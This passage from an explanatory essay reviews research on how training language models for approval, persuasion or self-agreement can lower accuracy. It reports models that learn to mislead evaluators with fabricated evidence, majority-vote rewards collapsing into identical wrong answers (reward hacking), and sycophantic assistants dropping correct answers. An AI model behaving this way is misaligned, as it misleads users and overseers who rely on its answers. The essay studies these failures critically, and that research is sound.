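Llama's social media posts are the exception. They became more popular and less often false, so engagement can rise without a loss of accuracy. Whether accuracy falls depends on how it varies with popularity among the texts the model already writes. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in success when it trained without the comments. Its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a point, while the share of flagged pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%.

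El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to people, who chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). So the gain with simulated customers carried over to real readers, at least for one model and one task. False claims can't explain most of the gain with real readers. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained pitches, and even if all of those won because of a false claim, they would account for little more than one of the six percentage points above an even split. As with the political conversations, the inaccuracy seems to be mostly a by-product of more appealing writing.

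The simulation differs from a real market in ways that matter. One model played all the customers, so any bias in its preferences affected every choice. El and Zou cite research on how simulated people can misrepresent real behaviour and amplify a model's biases. The simulated customers also never received the product. A real buyer would find out whether the watch case was silicone, and might return it or leave a review that hurt later sales. Training that accounted for returns would penalise some false product claims. Similar feedback would penalise fewer false claims in campaign statements or news posts, because most readers never check them.

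### More approval without more correct answers

Many developers train models on human approval, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model trained on people's judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only makes them look better.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators experienced in reading and question-answering saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and student programmers had ten minutes to judge whether it worked.

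| Training | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators kept up their effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer and ran slightly more tests on the trained model's programs.

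The examples that Wen and colleagues describe are the most direct evidence about coherence in these experiments. Before RLHF, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The model fabricated evidence both before and after training, but some of the earlier fabrications were nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later ones included convincing statistics. The researchers didn't count how often these changes occurred, but if the examples are typical, the model became more consistent while its accuracy stayed the same, and the added consistency made its errors harder to spot.

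### The cut stories

In 2026, researchers who had hoped to build on this work published a critical re-examination of it, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They reran the question task with the general reward model and at first got the same result, with reward rising and accuracy falling. Then they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

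The code turned out to cut each passage to roughly 480 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the cut passages with the full ones and classified 86–88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. In most cases, then, neither model had the information needed to identify the right answer, so training could only make the arguments sound more convincing.

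The researchers gave the full passage to both models. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

Because the re-examination changed several things at once, the researchers ran a check that kept the newer model and the reasoning but went back to the shortened passages and a reward model that had no access to the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell during training, so the slight fall in the original study must have depended on the older model or the way it answered. The researchers describe this as the disappearance of reward hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy. That claim is narrower than it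 may seem, because Wen and colleagues mainly found that approval rose while accuracy stayed roughly the same.

The re-examination in ICLR Blogposts didn't repeat the original study's tests with human evaluators, its training with the task-specific reward model, or its programming experiment. One run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the researchers couldn't afford more. They did find that the study's code truncated about a third of the programming problems, a milder version of the same fault.

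According to the re-examination, the original team defends the cut texts and limited information as realistic, because human graders often can't read a whole source either. But their paper doesn't mention these features and presents the training as standard practice. The defence is reasonable for the grader, who often does work without the source, but weaker for the model writing the answers, because a developer who wants correct answers would normally let the model read the document it's asked about.

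The human results still show that people with the passage in front of them accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. But they no longer show that ordinary RLHF causes this. They show what happens when neither the writer nor the reward model has the evidence, which is a narrower but still useful finding. Deep-research agents that fail to find enough sources are in a similar position, and they also tend to fabricate.

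### What the graders could check

The graders in the persuasion, courtroom and market experiments were in much the same position as the reward model that never saw the passage. The persuasion reward model scored replies from the conversation alone, the juror had only the prosecutor's claims, and the simulated customers never saw the product description. Training against such a grader can make claims sound better without making them more accurate.

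Accuracy improved, or fell less, when an auditor or grader that affected the reward could read the source. In the courtroom experiment, the auditor had the list of evidence, and its penalty reduced the fabrication that a better prompt had failed to prevent. In the other experiment, training taught nothing useful until both the writer and the grader were given the full passage. With the passage, training raised accuracy by 23 points. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the grader's access, because the penalty also changed what earned reward and the writer received the passage too.

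Evaluators with access to the passage also need enough time to read it. The human evaluators had the passage but still accepted 65–70% of the trained model's wrong answers. They had three minutes, and a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read carefully.

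## When agreement among a model's own statements is a sign of truth

When nobody has time to check a language model's answers against their sources, developers can instead measure how well the answers agree with each other. They can sample many answers to the same question or compare answers to related questions. Agreement is more likely to track accuracy than persuasiveness or narrative quality is, because statements that contradict each other can't all be true. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since false statements can also be consistent with each other.

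### Why agreement can be evidence

Suppose the clinic asks two technicians whether the refrigerator's compressor or its door seal failed first. Both causes are equally likely beforehand, and each technician is right 70% of the time. If they work independently, both are right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong 9% of the time. When they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore

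$$\frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.09} \approx 84\%$$

If the second technician just copies the first, they always agree, and the probability stays at 70%.

Agreement can be strong evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two technicians independently choose among seven possible causes, and each names the right one 40% of the time and each of the six wrong ones 10% of the time. They agree on the right cause 16% of the time and on a wrong one 6% of the time. An answer they agree on has a 73% chance of being right, although each technician is usually wrong.

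But some incidents may mislead many technicians in the same way. If 40% of technicians name the right cause and the other 60% all blame the compressor, two technicians who agree are right only 31% of the time. This can happen even if they never spoke to each other, because they may have learned the mistake from the same manual.

### What philosophers have proved about coherence

Coherentism is the view that what justifies a belief is how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. To find out whether a good fit makes beliefs more likely to be true, philosophers needed a way to measure it. In 1999, Tomoji Shogenji proposed dividing the probability that two claims are both true by what it would be if they were unrelated:

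$$C(A,B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

The result is 1 for unrelated claims, more than 1 if each makes the other more likely, and 0 if they can't both be true. Suppose that on any given night the compressor has a 1% chance of failing, the vaccine has a 2% chance of spoiling, and the chance of both is 0.8%. The measure is then 0.008/(0.01 × 0.02), or 40. The two claims fit together very well, but by the conjunction rule the pair is still less probable than the compressor failure alone.

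Coherence might matter more once witnesses have reported the claims. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann studied this in 2003 under conditions that favour coherence: each witness reports one claim, all are equally reliable, and none influences another. Let $a_i$ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly $i$ of the $n$ claims are false. Let $x$ be the chance that a witness reports a claim if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true. After all $n$ reports,

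$$P(\text{all true}) = \frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_nx^n}$$

The table applies this to two invented sets of three claims. In each set, the chance that all three are true is 10% before the reports.

| | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, reliable witnesses (x = 0.1) | All true, weak witnesses (x = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 92% | 31% |
| Set 2 | 20% | 0% | 70% | 83% | 35% |

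Set 1 can mislead only if the witnesses make two mistakes at once, which reliable witnesses seldom do. Weak witnesses do so fairly easily, so when they are the source, Set 2 is more credible because it usually takes three mistakes to mislead. A coherence measure that depends only on the claims ranks the two sets the same way whoever reports them, so it must be wrong for one kind of witness. Bovens and Hartmann proved that no such measure can avoid this problem.

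Erik Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 for witnesses who may each be reliable or just guessing. He also stressed that agreement can't create credibility when the individual reports have none. If witnesses are as likely to report a claim when it is false as when it is true, $x$ is 1 and the formula gives $a_0$, the probability before anyone spoke.

Defenders of coherence can reply that these theorems only rule out a rule without exceptions, and that coherence may still be good evidence in most cases. Shogenji argued for comparing only sets whose individual claims are equally probable. When two pairs of claims meet this condition, the more coherent pair is also more likely to be true, because multiplying his measure by $P(A)P(B)$ gives $P(A \text{ and } B)$. Even Olsson partly defended coherence, in 2007 work with Stefan Schubert. In simple cases, a higher value of Shogenji's measure makes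 it more likely that the witnesses are reliable, since people who are guessing seldom agree.

That last argument is the most useful for training, but it holds only if wrong answers seldom match. A model's answers all come from the same parameters, so they may well share mistakes, like the technicians who learned from one manual.

### Searching for answers that fit together

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for agreement inside the model instead of in its written answers. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading each one. They then trained a probe, a very small classifier, to convert the activations into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the two statements are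 true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, minimises

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The formula doesn't use correct answers. Its first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. Its second term is small when one of them is near zero, which stops the probe from giving 50% to every statement.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% when Burns and colleagues questioned the models directly and corrected for the models' bias towards one answer. Probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. The formula can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers scored it both ways and kept the better result, which relies slightly on the correct answers.

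*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) used consistency to change the model itself. The model writes some claims, then writes others that the first ones imply or contradict, and estimates the probability that each is true. The researchers then find the most probable set of true and false labels that contains no contradiction and train the model on those labels.

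Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to "the compressor's failure caused the warming", but only 20% to something this implies, that the inside was still cold when the compressor stopped. Accepting the first claim and rejecting the second has the highest probability (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48) but is contradictory. The highest-scoring consistent option is to reject both (0.32, compared with 0.12 for accepting both), so the model learns to reject the compressor theory. If it had started out 90% sure of that theory, accepting both would have scored 0.18 and rejecting both 0.08, so it would have learned to accept that the inside was still cold, contrary to the temperature log. The same procedure can therefore correct a theory the model holds weakly or lead it to reject the evidence against one it holds strongly.

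The method raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy at judging general factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5% without using any correct labels. When Akyürek and colleagues left out the consistency step, accuracy rose to only 77.5%. However, training on the model's first claims alone, without the implications and contradictions, gave 80.0%, and the difference between that and 83.5% could be due to chance.

A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. Before training, the model called both claims true in 34% of the pairs. The full method reduced this to 19%, and a version using only contradictions reduced it to 12%. But the contradictions-only version was no more accurate than the full method (72.0% against 73.0%), so greater consistency doesn't always mean greater accuracy.

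Deductive closure training can also spread false claims, because it helps a model absorb correct new information but works equally well when the information is wrong. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model invented facts to adopt and asked questions that depended on them. With ten such facts, its answers fitted them up to 41.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% after ordinary training on the facts alone.

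A more recent method labels thousands of examples together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximisation. (Jiaxin Wen also led the earlier study in which evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF.) The algorithm labels examples, such as proposed answers to questions, as true or false so as to maximise

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - (\text{number of contradictions})$$

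where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$ and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The probabilities come from a pretrained model, one that has only learned to continue text. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which tends to happen when all the labels follow one concept that the model has learned. Counting contradictions discourages trivial solutions, such as labelling everything true, because two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right.

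The algorithm starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps any change that raises $U$. It also keeps some that lower $U$, mostly early on, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor first guess. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
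| Judging maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The first two tasks have correct answers, and on these the method does nearly as well as training on those answers. This is the strongest evidence that self-agreement can lead a model to the truth. In the third task, each outside label comes from one human annotator and the answer key from the majority of four, so the result concerns human preference rather than accuracy.

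Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, but lower on maths and code. Another reward model scored the assistants, so this comparison doesn't measure accuracy either.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats coherence as the probability that the pretrained model assigns to a whole set of answers. According to the theory, preferring probable sets keeps a model from overfitting to a few labelled examples, and a pretrained model is the best available guide to which sets are probable because it has learned from so much text. The method is therefore limited by what the model learned from that text.

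### Majority votes as a reward

The simplest use of self-agreement is to sample many answers and take the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual justification: if each answer is independently right more than half the time, the majority is almost certain to be right once there are enough answers. If each answer is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right about 98% of the time.

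The same arithmetic can make voting less accurate than a single sample. If a model gives one particular wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, a vote among 101 samples will be wrong about 98% of the time. More samples only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often.

Using the vote as a reward makes this worse. Suppose the model answers a question ten times, giving the same wrong answer six times and the right answer four times. Answers that match the majority get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Under group relative policy optimisation, each wrong answer then has an advantage of +0.82 and each right answer has one of −1.22, so training makes the right answer rarer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that, in general, a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

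Whether a model's mistakes coincide matters more here than how accurate it is. A second model could be right just as seldom and still benefit from voting. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over twelve wrong answers, the right answer wins nearly every vote.

On competition mathematics, a model's most common answer is evidently right often enough for training on agreement to help at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times and rewarded agreement with the most common answer. They trained on three sets of problems and tested the model on others. Peak accuracy was about double the original model's with all three training sets, and with two of them it matched RL with correct answers.

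The third and largest set had 17,398 problems, many of them hard. Accuracy rose at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, whereas it kept improving in the run with correct answers. The reward jumped at the same time as the collapse, because the model had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Since all its samples agreed, it received a perfect score. This failure is worse than the one in the 60% example, because the model may also lose the answers that its majority originally got right.

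Two studies describe similar behaviour. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two answers from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science problems with a majority-vote reward, one about preparing a sugar solution and the other about the maximum speed of a wheel. In both cases the model worked out the correct result, then gave 0 as its final answer and earned full reward. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's answers to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition came to agree much faster under a voting reward than under training with correct answers, but without a matching improvement in accuracy.

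The damage may sometimes be limited to the final answer, though that still misleads a user who needs the answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models trained on majority votes scored about the same on tests of coding and general knowledge before and after the collapse. The models may have learned to put a fixed value in the answer box while keeping most of their reasoning intact. This explanation fits the science examples but not the random text that Shafayat and colleagues saw, so the collapse evidently takes more than one form.

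Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They tracked accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, which told them when to stop. Holding out 1% of the training problems was enough.
- They took the majority answers from the original model once and never updated them. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy.
- They kept only the easiest third of the problems, judged by how often the model's answers agreed. Accuracy then continued to rise over several passes through the data.

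The second result suggests that the continually updated vote contributed little to the gain, though it made the collapse possible. A fixed label can be wrong, but the model can't change it by giving the same answer to everything.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes two later safeguards that work similarly. One compares answers to related versions of a question and uses a slowly changing copy of the model as a guide. The other tries to detect when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong answer dominates. According to the survey, such safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

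### Many things besides truth are consistent

Contrast-consistent search relies on the assumption that few patterns other than truth take opposite values for a statement and its negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could assign a probability of 1 to the "Yes" statement and 0 to the "No" statement when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the score is perfect even though the probabilities don't depend on which statement is true.

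The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts asking whether a film review was positive. With these words added, the methods they tested, including contrast-consistent search, classified the reviews no better than chance. Many of the resulting probes instead detected which word was present.

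In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, so some deference to her was reasonable, but her opinion was random and the prompt contained the review itself.

A simpler method that finds the direction in which the activations vary most did almost as well as contrast-consistent search in the original experiments. The consistency formula may therefore have contributed little to the 2022 result. Truth may have been the most prominent difference between the statements in those datasets.

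Newer methods still have this problem. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B right and wrong solutions to maths problems. When the prompt showed a character agreeing with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of verb tense by less than two. Consistency alone doesn't determine the answer, because many sets of labels are consistent, and the methods tend to pick the one based on the feature most prominent to the model.

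In another test, Canavan and colleagues used a prompt that asked whether statements collected from a fact-checking site were correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the researchers mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. The researchers didn't test internal coherence maximisation, but they included a prompting method that needs less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work.

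To illustrate a concept their method can't find, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the algorithm to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because a model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Developers can easily spot a failure like this when they know the right labels, but when they don't, a set of labels based on political leaning looks just as consistent as one based on truth.

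### Consistent falsehoods in the training text

All these methods rely on what a model learned in pretraining, so it matters whether pretraining favours truth over a consistent falsehood. Krestnikov tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) by training language models from scratch. Each of 5,000 maths problems appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the errors were random. In the other, all the errors for a given type of problem followed a single false rule.

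To measure which solution a model preferred, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the truth, while smaller models showed no preference. With the false rule, no model preferred the truth, and the largest scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the right and wrong solutions were equally long. In a related experiment, models with up to 3 billion parameters scored between about 49% and 51% with a consistent rule and roughly 55% to 57% with random errors.

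The same thing happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs in which half the text had names swapped consistently, so that "France", for instance, always became "Japan". The models preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Frequency also mattered. When the false rule in the maths problems appeared four times as often as the true one, models preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

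The study's first version made a broader claim, that models favour truth in proportion to how much simpler it is to describe. Krestnikov withdrew that claim after finding that the experiments behind it had measured something else. Consistent falsehoods also vary in how well they resist correction. With one rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem, the truth's share was 55.6%, and the study has no tested explanation for this exception.

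The models are also far smaller than commercial ones and learned only by predicting text, so the study isn't direct evidence about rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. But it weakens the assumption that truth will be the most consistent pattern in what a model has learned. If a misconception appears in the training text as often as the truth and fits together equally well, a method that selects answers only for consistency has no obvious way to tell the two apart.

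### When self-agreement helps

A majority-vote reward helps on a question only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. A developer can check this by collecting correct answers to a sample of questions and counting how often the model's most common answer is right. Suppose it is right on 80% of them. If training only teaches the model to always give its most common answer, accuracy will move towards 80%, a clear gain for a model that starts at 60%.

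Accuracy falls on the other 20% of questions. The model might have answered these correctly 40% of the time before training, and afterward it never does. Its answers to these questions also used to vary, which could have warned a user that something was wrong. After training they all agree, so the user no longer gets that warning. Training for agreement can therefore make a model seem surer than it should be, even while its overall share of right answers rises.

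Methods that compare different claims need more than a majority for the right answer. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified form of their training improves an answer if related answers are usually right and seeing a right one helps enough. For example, if the related answers are right at least 80% of the time, seeing a right one must multiply the chance of answering correctly by at least 1.25, as in a rise from 60% to 75%. This resembles Olsson's point about witnesses, since the related answers need some reliability of their own before agreement with them counts as evidence.

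The clinic's report would be a poor candidate for this kind of training. Suppose the model writes 32 reports from the six findings, and 20 give the compressor as the cause while 12 mention the temperature log and leave the cause open. All the reports come from the same file and the same model, so the 20 that match are closer to copies than to independent evidence. A majority-vote reward would train the model to stop writing reports like the other 12. If the developer counts the reports without training on the result, the 20–12 split is still a useful sign that someone should read the log.

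## How coherence-seeking differs from sycophancy

Sycophancy shifts an answer towards the user's view, while coherence-seeking shifts it towards the account already in the text, which may be the user's, the model's own, or the one that most of the evidence suggests. When the clinic's manager already blames the compressor, either could lead a model to omit the temperature log from its report.

Rewarding a model for approval rather than truth can encourage both coherence-seeking and sycophancy. Researchers have studied the causes of sycophancy more closely and found several besides the reward.

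### What causes sycophancy

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. To see whether human feedback caused this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies for 23 features, such as truthfulness, and used the labels to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred.

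Some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's RL training, but best-of-n sampling with the same reward model made two of the three measured forms less common. The study shows that the reward sometimes favoured sycophancy, but sycophancy was already present before RL began, so earlier training must have contributed.

The best-known case of sycophancy came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy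 in check".

The thumbs reward is a plausible cause, but the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no test that removed one change at a time. Before the release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions.

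Sycophancy can also increase when training uses no reward. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, with no grader scoring the models' outputs. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

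As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. So something about the warm style, rather than fine-tuning in general, probably caused the warm models' extra errors. The researchers suspect that people tend to avoid contradicting others when they write in a friendly way, so a model that learns to sound friendly also learns to avoid contradicting users. But sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, because the warm models also made more mistakes on questions where the user had stated no belief to agree with.

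### Newer tests of the reward

Two studies from 2026 isolate the reward better. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for how training changes the chance that a model endorses a user's false belief. Let $p$ be that chance before training, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among answers that agree and answers that correct the user, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of training. The chance then changes by

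$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

When $m_1$ is 3 and $m_0$ is 2, the reward raises a 20% chance of agreeing by about 7 points, to 27%, but raises a 1% chance by only half a point. This kind of training can only amplify a habit the model already has.

To find out how often real rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The reward was responsible for these changes, because best-of-n doesn't alter the model.

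*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction, so agreeing with someone who is right doesn't count. In three large datasets of human preferences, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but much of this preference came in cases where agreement was appropriate.

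For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the results differed between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' replies, the more agreeable reply was preferred by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries, the less agreeable reply was preferred by 2.3 points. The bias towards agreement in human feedback evidently depends on who gives the feedback, what they read and what the researchers ask them. The researchers didn't train any models on the data in this part of the study.

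In a second experiment, which did train models, the researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they used Claude Opus to generate one grading rubric that emphasised it and another that rewarded its opposite. They then used RL to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each rubric. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics that emphasised the values and 36.9% with the opposite ones, and it was higher with the first kind for all 20 values. A neutral rubric gave 37.9%.

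Only the rubric differed between the copies, so this is good evidence that a reward can cause sycophancy. But the emphasised rubrics added only two points to the neutral rate, and the researchers had picked the values to make an effect likely. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, the differences were in both directions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect without any training. A short profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect, so the models were responding to who the user was, not merely to extra text.

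### When the user objects

The two failures are easiest to tell apart when a user challenges an answer. A sycophantic model may drop a correct answer and contradict what it said before, while a coherence-seeking model may keep a wrong answer because changing it would contradict the rest of the conversation.

When a user objects to a model's answer, the right response is often between sycophancy and coherence-seeking, because an objection is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, and users object to 20% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If a user objects, Bayes' rule lowers the odds that the answer is correct from 9:1 to 3:1, so the model should keep its answer but be only 75% sure of it. A sycophantic model would switch answers, while a coherence-seeking one would stay 90% sure.

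Sharma and colleagues found that assistants often switched answers when users challenged them. In one example, an assistant correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user doubted this, the assistant apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of the questions when challenged. These models are long out of date, but they show that a sycophantic model can readily contradict itself. The apology makes the contradiction read like a corrected mistake, so a judge who scores how well the conversation flows might not mark it down.

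The experiments in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 invented further claims to support a wrong answer show the opposite fault. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found both tendencies in the same models. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. It then received advice from an invented second model, with a stated accuracy for that model, and answered again. The researchers either left its first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".

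Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer unless it received opposing advice. Part of the difference is probably chance, because a model that can't see its first answer has to choose again, and its choice is partly random. But the models also gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule would justify. So the same model can be too likely to keep an answer it can see and still give too much weight to disagreement.

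Neither half of this result applies directly to clinical use. The advice came from another model, not from a user the tested model might try to please. The answers were also single letters, so sticking to one shows self-agreement rather than narrative quality. In a full report, a model can preserve an account in many more ways than by repeating a letter.

### A two-by-two test

A better test would vary the user's belief and the evidence separately. In half the runs, the user says nothing about the cause. In the other half, the user says a power cut spoiled the vaccine, which is unlikely because everything else on the same circuit kept running. In each group, half the files contain the original log, and the other half contain a log that fits the compressor theory, with the inside warming only after the compressor stopped.

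| | User gives no opinion | User blames a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Log fits the compressor theory | Both hypotheses: the report blames the compressor | Sycophancy: it blames a power cut. Coherence-seeking: it blames the compressor |
| Log conflicts with the compressor theory | Sycophancy: it reports the log and leaves the cause open. Coherence-seeking: it blames the compressor and omits or discounts the log | Sycophancy: it blames a power cut. Coherence-seeking: it blames the compressor and omits or discounts the log |

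The most informative comparison is in the left-hand column, where the user has given no opinion. If the model mishandles the conflicting log there, agreement with the user can't be the cause. The right-hand column shows whether the user's opinion can override an explanation that fits the evidence better. A model could fail both ways, so the results could support both hypotheses.

A coherence-seeking model might also build its account around the user's opinion, since that opinion is part of the text it reads. A third version could put the same sentence about a power cut in a note by a junior member of staff and leave the user's message neutral. A sycophantic model should follow the sentence much more often when it comes from the user than when it comes from the note. If the source makes no difference, the model is probably continuing from whatever it has read.

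Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to analyse famous poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked directly. They may have been deferring to the user or continuing from a false premise.

The test would need only about 80 reports for each cell of the table to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of reports that mention the log. The reports should cover many different incidents, since any one file may be unusual. Running the test on copies of a model from before and after training on a coherence score would also show whether that training was the cause.

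None of the sycophancy studies described above combines these two variations. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the user's belief but gave the model no file of evidence to weigh. Zhang and Li reversed the evidence in gene data to measure discounting, but did not vary the user's opinion. Kumaran and colleagues came closest by varying both the visible answer and the advice, but their questions had no conflicting evidence apart from the advice.

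### Long conversations about a user's theory

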